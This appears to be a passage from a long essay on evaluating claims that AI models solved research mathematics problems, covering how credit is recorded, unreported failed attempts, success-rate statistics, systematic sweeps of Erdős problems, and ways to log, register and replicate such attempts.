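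The existence claim is better supported. The symmetries in the final reply match the ones Lupsasca had derived, and they are too intricate for a lucky guess. The session supports the claim that GPT-5 Pro can find them after a physicist has posed a closely related problem. The only evidence on whether it could have found them alone is one failed attempt.

### Recording who did what

Lupsasca's session is short enough to print. Longer collaborations need some way to summarise the contributions, and authors have tried several.

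In the convex analysis study, Salim uses blue in the finished proof for ideas that mostly came from GPT-5 Pro and black for those that mostly came from him. An appendix reproduces the relevant part of the chat, with his comments on some of the model's mistakes in red. The result concerns a convex function φ, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, and a small disturbance th added to it. The sum may no longer be convex, so one replaces it with the largest convex function that lies nowhere above it. Salim wanted to show that, at almost every point, the replacement has the same slope as the sum to first order in t.

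GPT-5 Pro's first proofs were mostly wrong. It showed that φ rises at least quadratically away from the chosen point x, then wrongly inferred that φ curves strongly everywhere near x. After Salim pointed this out, the model proposed proving the formula at x alone and conjectured that the error there is exactly zero for small t, which Salim calls the key conjecture. He then suggested showing that the disturbed function stays above its tangent at x. The model proved this close to x but made repeated mistakes further away, and Salim finished that part himself. The model then produced the last step, about the slope, in one reply.

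The colours make it easy to see who contributed each part of the proof, but they can't show that an idea came out of an exchange. The model proposed the conjecture only after the expert reported an error precisely enough to rule out the earlier approach. Readers can see that order in the chat and disagree with how the colours assign credit.

Other authors describe the division of labour in general terms. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, Padhi (2026) reports on two months of work with Anthropic's Claude on problems posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. One problem was to find a chocolate bar with at least three winning first moves in Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting rectangular pieces from the bar and whoever eats the poisoned corner square loses. A bar of 10 by 42 squares has exactly three.

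Padhi writes that the model supplied the mathematical ideas, the proofs and the code. He chose the problems, ran the computations, enforced the checks and decided when to give up on an approach. Because his mathematical training consisted of one university course in multivariable calculus, he is unlikely to have supplied much advanced mathematics in the prompts, and specialists need to check the longer proofs.

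The expert describes his main contribution as adversarial. His most useful questions were what independently known quantity a result had been checked against, what the output would look like if it were wrong, and how long a computation would take. These are close to neutral requests, since they apply to almost any problem. His choices were less routine. When the model kept returning to the same ideas, he made it state what would falsify each new proposal and keep a record of the approaches it had ruled out. He thinks an unsupervised run would have produced a confident and largely incorrect document. He is the person best placed to judge this, and his view counts against the autonomy claim.

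The paper also lists errors, which few demonstrations do. In one case, a programming fault filled a matrix with noise, so a search reported no solution at any size. In another, a pattern in Chomp positions held for five consecutive values and failed at the sixth. Comparison with an independently known quantity, not inspection, exposed every listed error. This suggests that readers should give outside checks more weight than an expert's impression that an argument looked sound.

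But a general statement doesn't show who did what at a particular moment. One sign error corrupted two days of output until somebody noticed that the discrepancy was exactly twice a known term. Padhi does not say who noticed. This was self-correction if the model did, and a detailed error report if Padhi did. The paper does not reproduce the conversations, so we can't use the coding scheme to determine which it was.

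Feng and colleagues propose a more compact format, the human-AI interaction card. It lists the main exchanges in order, showing who asked for what and what the model returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. They combine it with a classification on two axes. One axis has three levels of autonomy:

- H, primarily human: the AI's contributions are minor or auxiliary.
- C, collaboration: both sides contribute something essential.
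- A, essentially autonomous: the AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The other axis is the result's mathematical significance, from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. Keeping the two axes separate is useful because a model can produce a trivial result without any help. Aletheia's solutions to four of the Erdős problems are rated A0, and its solution to Problem 1051 is rated A1.

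The calculation of eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, is rated A2, where level 2 means publishable in a research journal. The card for that paper shows three human requests, one for each of three types of group, and three fully correct replies. Each request is coded as a task statement. Few published cases come closer to supporting a claim of autonomy, although people chose the question and wrote the final paper.

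The card on Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo's work on inequalities for networks is less complete. It shows them asking for a difficult extension, receiving an outline with the crucial ideas from Aletheia, and working out the details. It omits the choice among different models' replies. Feng and colleagues mention in a footnote elsewhere in the paper that other models had received the same prompt and that only Aletheia's output was useful.

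The levels also leave room for disagreement. Feng and colleagues place a result in H when AI merely inspires a person to have the key idea. They don't say how to classify a result when a person's question prompts the model to have the key idea, as Rajagopal's may have done in the Gowers session. For levels C and A, they suggest publishing at least the most important raw prompts and outputs, those containing the AI's essential new insights. An author who does this could still leave out an earlier prompt that made the insight possible, because it looked unimportant.

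*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scale, which classifies the working arrangement instead of the result. Level 0 is no AI, level 1 is a consultant, level 2 a typist, level 3 a collaborator and level 4 a research associate. A consultant answers questions in a chat window. A research associate is an agent that plans and runs experiments for hours or days while the researcher periodically reviews its report. Gowers used a chat window, which would put his session at level 1, though the model supplied most of the new mathematics. An arrangement that gives the model little autonomy can therefore produce a result that Feng and colleagues would rate highly for autonomy.

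Prompts during a run may also contain no hints because the researcher has already given them. Zimmer and colleagues report one session of more than 20 hours without human intervention. But in their system, the researcher first supplies a plan, which can include failed strategies and promising directions, and the agent reads a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. For agents, the coding therefore has to include the plan and the instruction file.

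A single level of autonomy doesn't describe a long project very well. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on a mathematics and search model, reports how independently AI worked on different parts of the research behind the model. The contributors rated experimentation and deployment at the fourth level of their scale, and the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms at the second. These ratings are the contributors' own opinions, but they differ enough to support the paper's conclusion that autonomy is better described task by task.

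For the homogenization project, Liu and colleagues list six subproblems, with the difficulty of each and who solved it. People solved the only one rated easy, a routine expansion that AIM kept getting wrong, and one rated medium. AIM did most or all of the work on two of the hard ones. Coding the whole project as Level C would be accurate, but it would hide that the model struggled with the step people found easiest. A code for each subproblem, together with the full chat, gives readers far more of what they need.

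### Ryu as a filter

An expert can do much of the work by rejecting wrong arguments, even when the prompts contain few mathematical hints. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used GPT-5 on a question about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a faster version of gradient descent from 1983. Mathematicians knew that the method quickly drives a function's value towards its minimum, but not whether the successive points settle on a single location when the minimum occurs at many. *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) proves that they do, and its abstract describes the discovery as heavily assisted by ChatGPT.

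OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) describes the work, though the company has an obvious interest in the story. Ryu spent around twelve hours over three days and went through nearly a dozen approaches. The model often produced arguments that looked plausible but failed on inspection. Ryu dropped the approaches he judged hopeless and pursued those that seemed promising. The model eventually proposed a way to restructure the equations. The proposal was wrong as written, but Ryu recognised something useful in its structure, developed it himself, returned to the model with targeted questions, and wrote the final proof himself.

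Most of these decisions were choices among the model's replies, and they mattered a lot. Someone choosing at random among twelve equally plausible approaches would have about an 8% chance of picking the right one, and even then the proof would contain a mistake. A proof checker could have rejected the wrong arguments, but it would also have rejected the useful proposal. Seeing that an incorrect argument contained a correct idea required someone who knew the subject, so the model could not be said to have worked autonomously here even if Ryu had never typed a hint.

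According to *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Ryu gave the model a proof of the continuous-time version of the problem, in which a smooth curve replaces the sequence of points, and stated the desired extension as a theorem. This counts as a partial solution under the coding scheme. But Salim says Ryu announced a proof of the continuous-time version made with GPT-5 Pro's help, so the supplied proof may have been partly the model's work. Tracing an idea to its origin can therefore mean reading more than one session, which is possible here because Ryu shared chat logs when he announced the result.

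The evidence that the model helped Ryu is stronger than the evidence that it worked autonomously. Ryu credits it with several of the key steps and estimates that the work could have taken him weeks without it. He adds that he would have given up after three days, and that the model's steady supply of ideas kept him going. This is his own estimate of what would have happened without the model, but it describes a benefit missed by the coding scheme, which records only what the expert gave the model.

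### What a full transcript protects against

Most simply, a transcript protects against faulty memory. People who write up a collaboration weeks later may misremember who first had an idea, or leave out a question that seemed minor at the time. A full transcript of the Gowers session would show when Rajagopal's question reached the model and what the model had proposed by then.

A transcript also reveals hints that an author chose not to report. OpenAI claimed to have solved six of the ten First Proof questions, but one solution soon proved flawed. Feng and colleagues, whose employer had a competing system, point out that OpenAI admitted the solutions involved human guidance but did not disclose what that guidance was. Experts may accept the remaining five proofs, but without the prompts nobody can compare them with Aletheia's as evidence of autonomy.

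Silent editing is harder to detect, because a chat pasted into a paper can look complete when it isn't. Salim states that he extracted his chat from a longer one and edited it minimally, and he marks the cuts. The prompts in Lupsasca's printed session use the report's equation numbers, so they can't be exactly what he typed, but he also links to a shared log. A log on the provider's site is better evidence than pasted text because the author can't easily change individual lines.

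A transcript that includes the model's tool use can also reveal an undisclosed web search, which matters when a solution is already online. Bubeck checked for this in his gradient-descent experiment. Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's reasoning logs for four Erdős problems that it had solved and for which people later found earlier solutions. They found no sign that it had copied those solutions directly, but they acknowledge that it could still have absorbed a solution during training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

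### Gaps and the records that would close them

Even a complete and unedited transcript leaves out much of what produced the result. Most of what is missing is easy to record at the time but hard to reconstruct later.

| Gap | Extra record |
|---|---|
| Other sessions | A dated log of every session on the task, including abandoned ones |
| Thinking away from the screen | Short notes, written before each prompt, on why the expert is sending it |
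| Why the expert chose the task | A dated note from before the first prompt, listing the alternatives and what the expert already knew |
| Hidden reasoning | The full reasoning log, if the provider keeps one and will release it |
| Stored user memory | A copy of the saved memories and personal instructions, or proof that they were off |
| Later changes to the model | The exact version, date, settings and tools, plus an archived copy if the model is downloadable |

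Other sessions matter even when the author isn't hiding anything. Ryu found that GPT-5 checked its work better in a new chat than in the chat where it had done the work, so some of the checking took place outside the main conversation. Lupsasca reports two sessions but links to only one. A log of all the sessions would also show how many attempts the published success came from.

The expert's thinking away from the screen is the hardest contribution to record. An expert may spend an afternoon working on paper and return with one short question that contains the result. Colleagues also contribute. Salim started from a lemma by the mathematician Wilfrid Gangbo, who later reviewed the proof of the main proposition and commented on the study. We know this from the acknowledgements, and a chat with a model would not normally record it. Kapoor and colleagues' rule is that evaluators should record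 why people intervened, and notes on each prompt extend it. These notes still depend on the expert's honesty and self-knowledge, but a note written before the reply arrives can't be influenced by how well the prompt worked.

The choice of task can decide the outcome before the session starts. Ryu suspected that his problem had a simple solution that nobody had found. Feng and colleagues explain that three of their papers came from a wider benchmarking effort in which Aletheia made no progress on most problems. The card for the eigenweights paper describes the session accurately but omits this background. A reader who took the card's three correct replies as typical would badly overestimate Aletheia.

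Chat products often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, or just how long it took, so Lupsasca could only speculate about whether the model had found a change of coordinates. Google DeepMind could examine Aletheia's reasoning because it runs the system, but outside users see only what the provider chooses to show. Even a full log would need careful interpretation, because a model's written reasoning is not always an accurate account of how it reached its answer.

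Some chat products also save information from earlier conversations and add it to later ones. Two users who type the same prompt may then be giving the model different information, and their transcripts may not show it. Lupsasca started a new instance for his second session, but the case study doesn't mention memory settings. If memory was on, information from the first session could have carried over and affected the comparison between the two. Turning memory off before starting would remove the doubt.

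Models also change after publication, sometimes under the same product name. Bubeck and colleagues warn that results may depend on fine details of the prompts and follow-up messages and can be hard to reproduce. A new model version makes that harder. If someone later sends the same prompts and gets a worse answer, the cause could be chance, a different version or a missing part of the original record. An exact version number lets them check whether they are testing the same model. Once a provider withdraws that version, nobody outside the company can repeat the session, even with a complete transcript.

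## Counting the attempts that failed

Even a complete transcript covers only the attempt that the expert chose to publish. To estimate how often such attempts succeed, a reader also needs to know the total number of attempts, including those that nobody wrote up.

### Where attempts disappear

Attempts can go unreported at four levels. The lowest is the single reply. Many chat products let a user regenerate an answer, and a shared log may show only the version the user kept. The next level is the whole session, when someone tries the same task more than once. Lupsasca told readers that his first session had failed, but if he had published only the second, it would have looked like a success on the first try.

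Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to AI models in December 2025. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were. They first announced a solution to Problem 333, but it turned out that Erdős had already settled that question in a 1977 paper. By 4 January they had the solution to Problem 728. Even if the write-up of that solution is accurate in every detail, a reader can't work out from it how often GPT-5.2 succeeds without a count of the other problems in the batches.

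The last level of selection is among experts. Even if everyone tried one task once, the people who succeeded would be more likely to publish. According to Quanta, Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, rather than AI companies, had produced most of the new results on Erdős problems up to the spring of 2026. Nobody knows how many such people tried. An author can count their own replies, sessions and tasks, but can't count other people's attempts.

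The number of attempts multiplies across experts, problems and sessions. If ten experts each open four sessions on each of five problems, they make 200 attempts in total, though none of them would feel they had tried very often.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds and N the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

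P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1.5%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. Ten attempts give a 14% chance of at least one success, 50 give 53%, and 200 give about 95%. The ten experts will therefore probably have a success to publish, even though about 197 of their 200 attempts will fail.

A reported success can be much weaker evidence when failed attempts go unreported. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a model succeeds in 50% of attempts or in 2%. An expert announces a single attempt in advance and succeeds. The probability of this is 0.5 under one hypothesis and 0.02 under the other, so the result favours the higher rate by 25 to 1. Now suppose people make 200 attempts and report only that at least one succeeded. Under the 50% hypothesis, this was practically certain. Under the 2% hypothesis, its probability was 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, so the report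 favours the higher rate by only about 1.02 to 1.

If a reader starts out thinking the 2% rate is ten times as likely as the 50% rate, the single announced attempt should lead them to think the 50% rate is two and a half times as likely as the 2% rate. After the other report, they should still think the 2% rate is nearly ten times as likely, even though the transcript of the successful session could be identical in both cases.

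Leaving out the failures distorts the evidence, but making many attempts does no harm by itself. If the same people disclosed that exactly three of the 200 attempts succeeded, the count would favour the 2% rate over the 50% rate by a factor of more than 10^50.

The lower confidence bound on the success rate also shrinks as the number of attempts grows. One success in one attempt gives a 95% lower bound of 5%. If a reader knows only that at least one of N attempts succeeded, the bound is 1 − 0.95^(1/N), which is about 0.5% for ten attempts and 0.026% for 200.

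If the check on the outcome is sound, failed attempts don't weaken the claim that a model solved a problem once, since a correct proof is correct however many attempts it took. But if the check is weak, every attempt adds another chance of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem at all, and a hurried reader accepts 1% of its wrong proofs. After 200 attempts, there is an 87% chance that the reader has accepted at least one. So when the only check is that somebody found the answer convincing, unreported failures can undermine even the claim that the model solved the problem once.

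### Tao on reporting bias

In a post on 17 January, Tao (2026) called the reluctance to disclose negative results one of the biggest statistical biases in judging AI tools. A person or company whose tool makes no progress on an open problem has little incentive to report the failure, and if they do, the report is less likely to spread on social media.

Tao praised a database that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had set up to document both the successes and failures of leading language models on open problems. On that evidence, he put the true success rate for Erdős problems at only "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that rate would still yield roughly six to twelve solutions, which he considered impressive. But the successes were overwhelmingly among the easiest problems, and he saw no sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

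The Decoder's short article *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* covered both the database and a new success, Neel Somani's use of the model on Problem 281. Tao described the resulting proof as perhaps the most unambiguous case so far of an AI solving an open problem. Someone who read only the first paragraph would have learned that the model could solve an Erdős problem, but not that it usually couldn't.

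A rate of 1 to 2% is an average over problems of very uneven difficulty, so it doesn't apply to any particular problem. Once a model has solved the easy problems, they are no longer open, and the same model would score lower on those that remain, so a success rate that stayed at 2% over time would be a sign of progress.

Models did improve quickly after January. In May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call this and two other AI solutions a watershed, because many mathematicians had already written papers on those problems. They also quote Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, where he repeated his complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not."

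Their paper introduces a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose them as the most interesting and apparently difficult Erdős problems left. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Tao's remark about the median problem is therefore probably out of date. But the count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and after any number of attempts, so 17 out of 68 is not a success rate either.

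### Four systematic sweeps

In a sweep, a team runs a model on every problem in a list and reports the result for the whole list. Readers then know the denominator, although it may not measure what they expect. Google DeepMind has published two sweeps of Erdős problems, both described in Quanta Magazine. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom ran five models on their 68 conjectures. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints in a dataset called OpenConjecture and tested a random sample.

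| Sweep | Denominator | Reported successes | Share | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 problems marked open | 13 "addressed", 4 or 5 of them with new solutions | 1.9% (under 1% for new solutions) | Screening by a model, then experts |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 68 conjectures, one attempt each | 2 for the best model | 3% | Lean |
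| OpenConjecture, October 2026 | 200 random conjectures, up to three passes each | 125 candidate solutions | 62.5% | Another instance of the same model |

Most of the 13 problems in DeepMind's January sweep already had published solutions. Quanta counts four new solutions among them, and *From Solvers to Research* counts five. The paper warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs and points out that the 700 relies on the website's unverified "open" label. Some of the remaining 687 problems may have old solutions too. A model screened the answers before experts evaluated them, so if it rejected a correct proof, the sweep would have recorded a failure.

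The May sweep covered every Erdős statement that volunteers had by then translated into a formal language. Some of these were parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine successes belong to seven problems. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of these, and for one of the others it had proved only a variant. The 2.5% figure is therefore correct as a share of formal statements, but not as a share of Erdős problems.

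Adamczewski and Bloom avoided most of these difficulties by fixing the conjectures, the budget and the checking procedure in advance. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no human guidance, and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours. It had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

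The fixed budget affected the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the team calculated its spending using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. This gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget, and it spent $405 disproving Problem 1, a 1931 conjecture by Erdős. After recalculating the costs, the team did not count this result. Had they not set a limit beforehand, they could have reported, without objection, three successes out of 68.

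They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and reported these separately. Across all attempts the model resolved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 | 6 |
| Problem 126 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Problem 548 | 3 | 1 |
| Problem 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 |

The formula above goes wrong because the chance of success differs from problem to problem, as these counts show. Of the 192 attempts in the table, 14 (7%) succeeded. If each attempt had a 7% chance regardless of the problem, the chance of six successes out of six on Problem 74 would be about one in seven million. Repeating sessions on one problem raises the chance of a success less than the formula suggests, because a model that has failed twice is probably facing a problem it can't solve. Trying new problems is a more efficient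 way to get a publishable success, and a transcript is least likely to reveal this kind of selection.

Counting the failures also raises the cost of a result. Astra's successful benchmark attempts on Problems 74 and 126 cost $218 and $247, but Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000, because about 97% of attempts produce nothing. The five resolutions together cost more than $220,000, an average of at least $44,000 each. An author who published only the Problem 74 session and its cost would understate the cost of finding such a result by a factor of 45 or more.

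Even when a count has a clear denominator, readers may not notice that it includes every question on which at least one of several attempts succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round of First Proof, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten unpublished research questions, and seven questions received at least one passing grade. A mathematician who uses only one of the systems should expect fewer than seven passes. If the four systems succeeded independently, each would need a success rate of only 26% for an average of seven questions in ten to receive at least one pass.

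OpenConjecture has the most representative sample and the weakest check. Jenne and colleagues started with 3,030 conjectures that a small model had labelled as open, removed those from papers without a mathematics classification, and used a stronger model to filter the rest, which left 1,924. They drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted all 200 and produced a candidate proof or counterexample for 82. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro received the 118 unresolved conjectures together with the earlier attempts, and produced candidates for 26 more. GPT-6 Astra Pro produced candidates for 17 of the remaining 92.

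In total, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh instance of the same model accepted 105 of them (84%), but it may make the same mistakes as the instance that produced them. No expert checked the results, and Jenne and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates of newly solved problems.

Even correct results may be routine or already known. The reviewing model classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would try them as a matter of course. Some, such as a graph with a single point, were so simple that whoever posed the conjecture had probably just forgotten to exclude them. Later preprints had already settled nine of the conjectures for which a model offered an accepted proof, although three of those nine proofs used an independent argument.

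The 62.5% is not directly comparable with the 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, because OpenConjecture includes questions that nobody had yet tried to answer, while most of Bloom's 68 have resisted attempts for decades. The comparison does show how widely problems described only as "open" can differ in difficulty. A demonstration that solves a conjecture from a recent preprint could be one of dozens available for about a dollar each, the median cost of the first pass.

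### The denominator behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI companies have usually published only their successes. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company did not disclose how many. If OpenAI had solved one problem in ten, and each failure had cost as much as a success, the true cost per result would have been ten times the advertised figure.

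OpenAI gave more information when it released 722 manuscripts in October. The model was given roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, which takes the figure from OpenAI's repository. The 722 manuscripts are the results that the company judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

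OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Dividing the number of families by the 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%, which is a better estimate than the 18% from dividing the number of manuscripts. The true rate could be higher if the model also solved problems that OpenAI considered too minor to publish, or if some families cover several of the original problems. It would be lower if proofs turn out to be wrong, and Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported in the same week that several papers had already been retracted or amended.

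The 4,000 is also a count of problems, not runs. If the model had ten independent runs at each problem, a 1% success rate per run would be enough to solve 9.6% of them. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

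Engadget adds that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. The company said only that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average leaves out the thousands of problems that produced no result, which may have taken longer because a model can stop early if it finds a proof. An independent panel of mathematicians, formed to advise AI companies, had urged them to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

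Still, "about 9% of some 4,000 problems, before independent checking" is far more informative than "hundreds of breakthroughs". It gives a rough idea of the success rate, so a mathematician with one favourite problem can see that the model will probably fail on it. The most useful addition would be a list of all 4,000 problems with the outcome for each. Readers could then see how OpenAI had chosen them and which kinds the model couldn't solve.

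### How a record of failures can mislead

A record of failures helps readers avoid overestimating the success rate and underestimating the cost. It also shows other experts where the model gets stuck. Astra's 172 failed attempts on 56 conjectures are good evidence that those conjectures were beyond it at that budget, which is useful to anyone planning to spend $300 on one of them. However, a record can be badly biased even if the people keeping it are honest.

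It can be difficult to decide what counts as an attempt. If a loosely defined database counts a one-line question to a free chatbot and a 72-hour run with a $300 budget as one attempt each, the resulting rate applies to neither. Technical failures need a rule too. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded attempts from their additional counts if an infrastructure fault ended them before a verdict, which is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the problem. But an expert working alone might be tempted to blame any disappointing session on a fault.

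People may also record their failures only after they succeed. Suppose 100 users each try a problem until they solve it or have failed five times, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. About ten users will succeed, after three attempts on average. If those ten report every failed attempt, readers will count ten successes in 30 attempts and conclude that the model succeeds a third of the time. The other 90 users made about 450 failed attempts and had no result to write about. Asking authors to mention their failures doesn't solve this, because the request doesn't reach people who never wrote anything.

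Tasks that an expert drops early are the easiest to forget. Suppose an expert starts 20 problems, drops 12 after one unpromising reply, works seriously on eight and solves two. They may sincerely remember a success rate of two in eight, or 25%, but they solved only two of the 20 problems they started, or 10%. The dropped problems count as attempts, even though dropping them was a sensible use of time and recognising them early is part of what the expert contributes.

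### Keeping a log

One sentence is enough when there is little to disclose. In the report by Bubeck and colleagues, Bubeck says he had not tried his step-size experiment on any other paper, so readers don't have to wonder whether he picked the best of 20. His statement doesn't cover similar experiments by other people, which he couldn't have counted. He also reported what the model failed to do, which makes it easier to believe that he would have published a complete failure.

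An expert who has tried more problems can write a slightly longer sentence: "Between 3 and 20 March I tried 14 problems in 31 sessions; two led to proofs, five to partial results and seven to nothing." This takes little space in a paper, but the expert has to keep a log. The log entries below are for an invented attempt.

| Field | When to fill it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | Before the first prompt | 9; 12 March |
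| Task and where it came from | Before the first prompt | Question 4 in a colleague's survey |
| Criterion for success | Before the first prompt | A proof for all n that a specialist accepts |
| Model, app and settings | Before the first prompt | Exact version, web search off, memory off |
| Planned budget | Before the first prompt | Three sessions or four hours |
| Expert's estimate of the chance of success | Before the first prompt | 15% |
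| Budget used | At the end | Two sessions, 17 prompts, 95 minutes |
| Outcome | At the end | Success, partial result, failure, dropped or void |
| Reason for stopping | At the end | Same error in three successive proofs |
| Who checked, and how | At the end | Nobody; no complete proof to check |
| Where the transcripts are | At the end | Folder 9 |

An attempt starts when the expert sends the first prompt about the task, and it gets a number even if it ends a minute later. Dropped attempts count as failures in the success rate. The expert marks an attempt void only for a fault such as a crash, and the published summary should give the number of void attempts so readers can see whether it is suspiciously high. If the expert changes the question during a session, the new question gets its own entry, with a note on where it came from.

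People will be most tempted to skip the field for the estimated chance of success. Filling it in takes a few seconds, and after 20 or 30 entries the estimates show whether the expert can tell in advance which tasks suit the model. If tasks marked 50% succeed much more often than tasks marked 5%, part of the success rate is due to the expert's choice of tasks, and a colleague who chooses differently should expect a different rate.

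### Registering attempts beforehand

The owner of a private log can leave out entries or never publish it. Registration is more reliable because the expert records the list of tasks, the criterion for success, the model and the budget in a public, time-stamped place before the first prompt. If no result follows, anyone can see that it is missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason. Registration is also the best way to account for the 90 users who failed and never wrote anything, provided that most of them register.

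FrontierMath Erdős comes close to this. Bloom selected the conjectures before the runs that counted, and the list is now public, so nobody can quietly swap a hard conjecture for an easier one when testing the next model. However, published solutions to the 17 solved conjectures may enter the training data of new models, which is a problem for later tests. Adamczewski and Bloom propose leaving out any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

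Registration has drawbacks for a single expert in conversation with a model. One is that good sessions change direction. Gowers went on from two-fold sums to h-fold sums only because the model had done well, so a plan written that morning would have covered the least interesting part of the result. A public plan can also give a research idea away to competitors, though a sealed deposit that becomes public after a year would avoid this. The paperwork might stop people from trying things on a quiet afternoon, which is how many of the useful demonstrations began. Registration is also easy to cheat, since an expert can try 20 tasks in private and register the one that worked.

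Registration adds almost nothing to an existence claim with a strong check, such as a Lean proof of a statement that specialists agree on. It is more useful for a claim about a success rate, because failures are as much a part of the evidence as successes, and the author has every reason to remember the successes better. A sensible compromise is to explore freely while keeping a log, then register a new batch of tasks and report every outcome if the results suggest a rate worth claiming. The batch can be small. If the exploration suggested a success rate of 50% but the true rate is 2%, ten registered tasks would all fail about 82% of the time, compared with about once in a thousand batches if the true rate is 50%.

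## Repeating the result without the expert's guidance

A complete log shows how often an expert and a model succeed together, but it doesn't separate what each contributed. To find that out, someone has to repeat the result with less help from the expert. The table lists four ways to do this, starting with the weakest.

| Repetition | What remains of the expert | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts in fresh sessions | Every hint and correction in the prompts | Reliability on this task, with this guidance |
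| Same task with hints removed one at a time | The hints still in place | Autonomy, hint by hint |
| A different person who doesn't know the answer | The task statement | Whether success needed the expert's knowledge, and a first test of generality over experts |
| Fixed protocol with no human turns | The choice of task and the wording of the prompts | Autonomy, and its success rate if there are enough runs |

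A session with only one prompt is easy to repeat. In a longer session, most prompts respond to a particular reply. If the expert's fourth prompt corrects a sign error, it makes no sense in a fresh session where the model made a different mistake. One solution is to copy the conversation up to some point and generate the next reply many times. This shows how lucky that reply was, but the earlier replies stay fixed, including any that were lucky. If a session depended on three replies that each had a 50% chance of being good enough, repeating only the last would suggest a success rate of 50%, when the whole session would succeed 12.5% of the time.

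An experiment that removes hints starts with a coded transcript. Three hints require five versions: one with all the hints, three with a single hint missing, and one with none. The version with none is necessary because hints can substitute for each other. If either of two hints would have been enough, removing each one separately changes nothing, and a reader might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Running each version ten times would make 50 runs. For Lupsasca's warm-up question, two versions would have been enough.

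A different person receives only the task statement and the same budget, and can write any prompts they like. If they succeed, the expert's knowledge of the answer wasn't necessary. A failure is harder to interpret, because the two people may differ in skill as well as in what they know. It is therefore better to recruit someone about as skilled as the expert, or to give the same expert a similar task whose answer only a colleague has seen.

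A fixed protocol specifies the prompts, budget, number of runs and scoring rule before the first run, and a script can send every prompt. Even when a run has "no human turns", a person has contributed by choosing the task and writing the prompts.

### The hypergraph problem

Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* describes a problem that the mathematician Will Brian contributed to a benchmark of unsolved questions. A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points. For any selection of these groups, one can count the points that lie in exactly one selected group. H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point is in at least one group and this count never exceeds n.

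For example, take three points A, B and C, with the groups {A, B} and {A, C}. Either group alone gives a count of 2. The two together also give a count of 2, because A is in both groups and so is not counted. H(2) is therefore at least 3. A known recipe gives similar arrangements for every n, with 43 points when n = 15. The task was to beat the recipe by a constant factor, with the improvement starting no later than n = 15.

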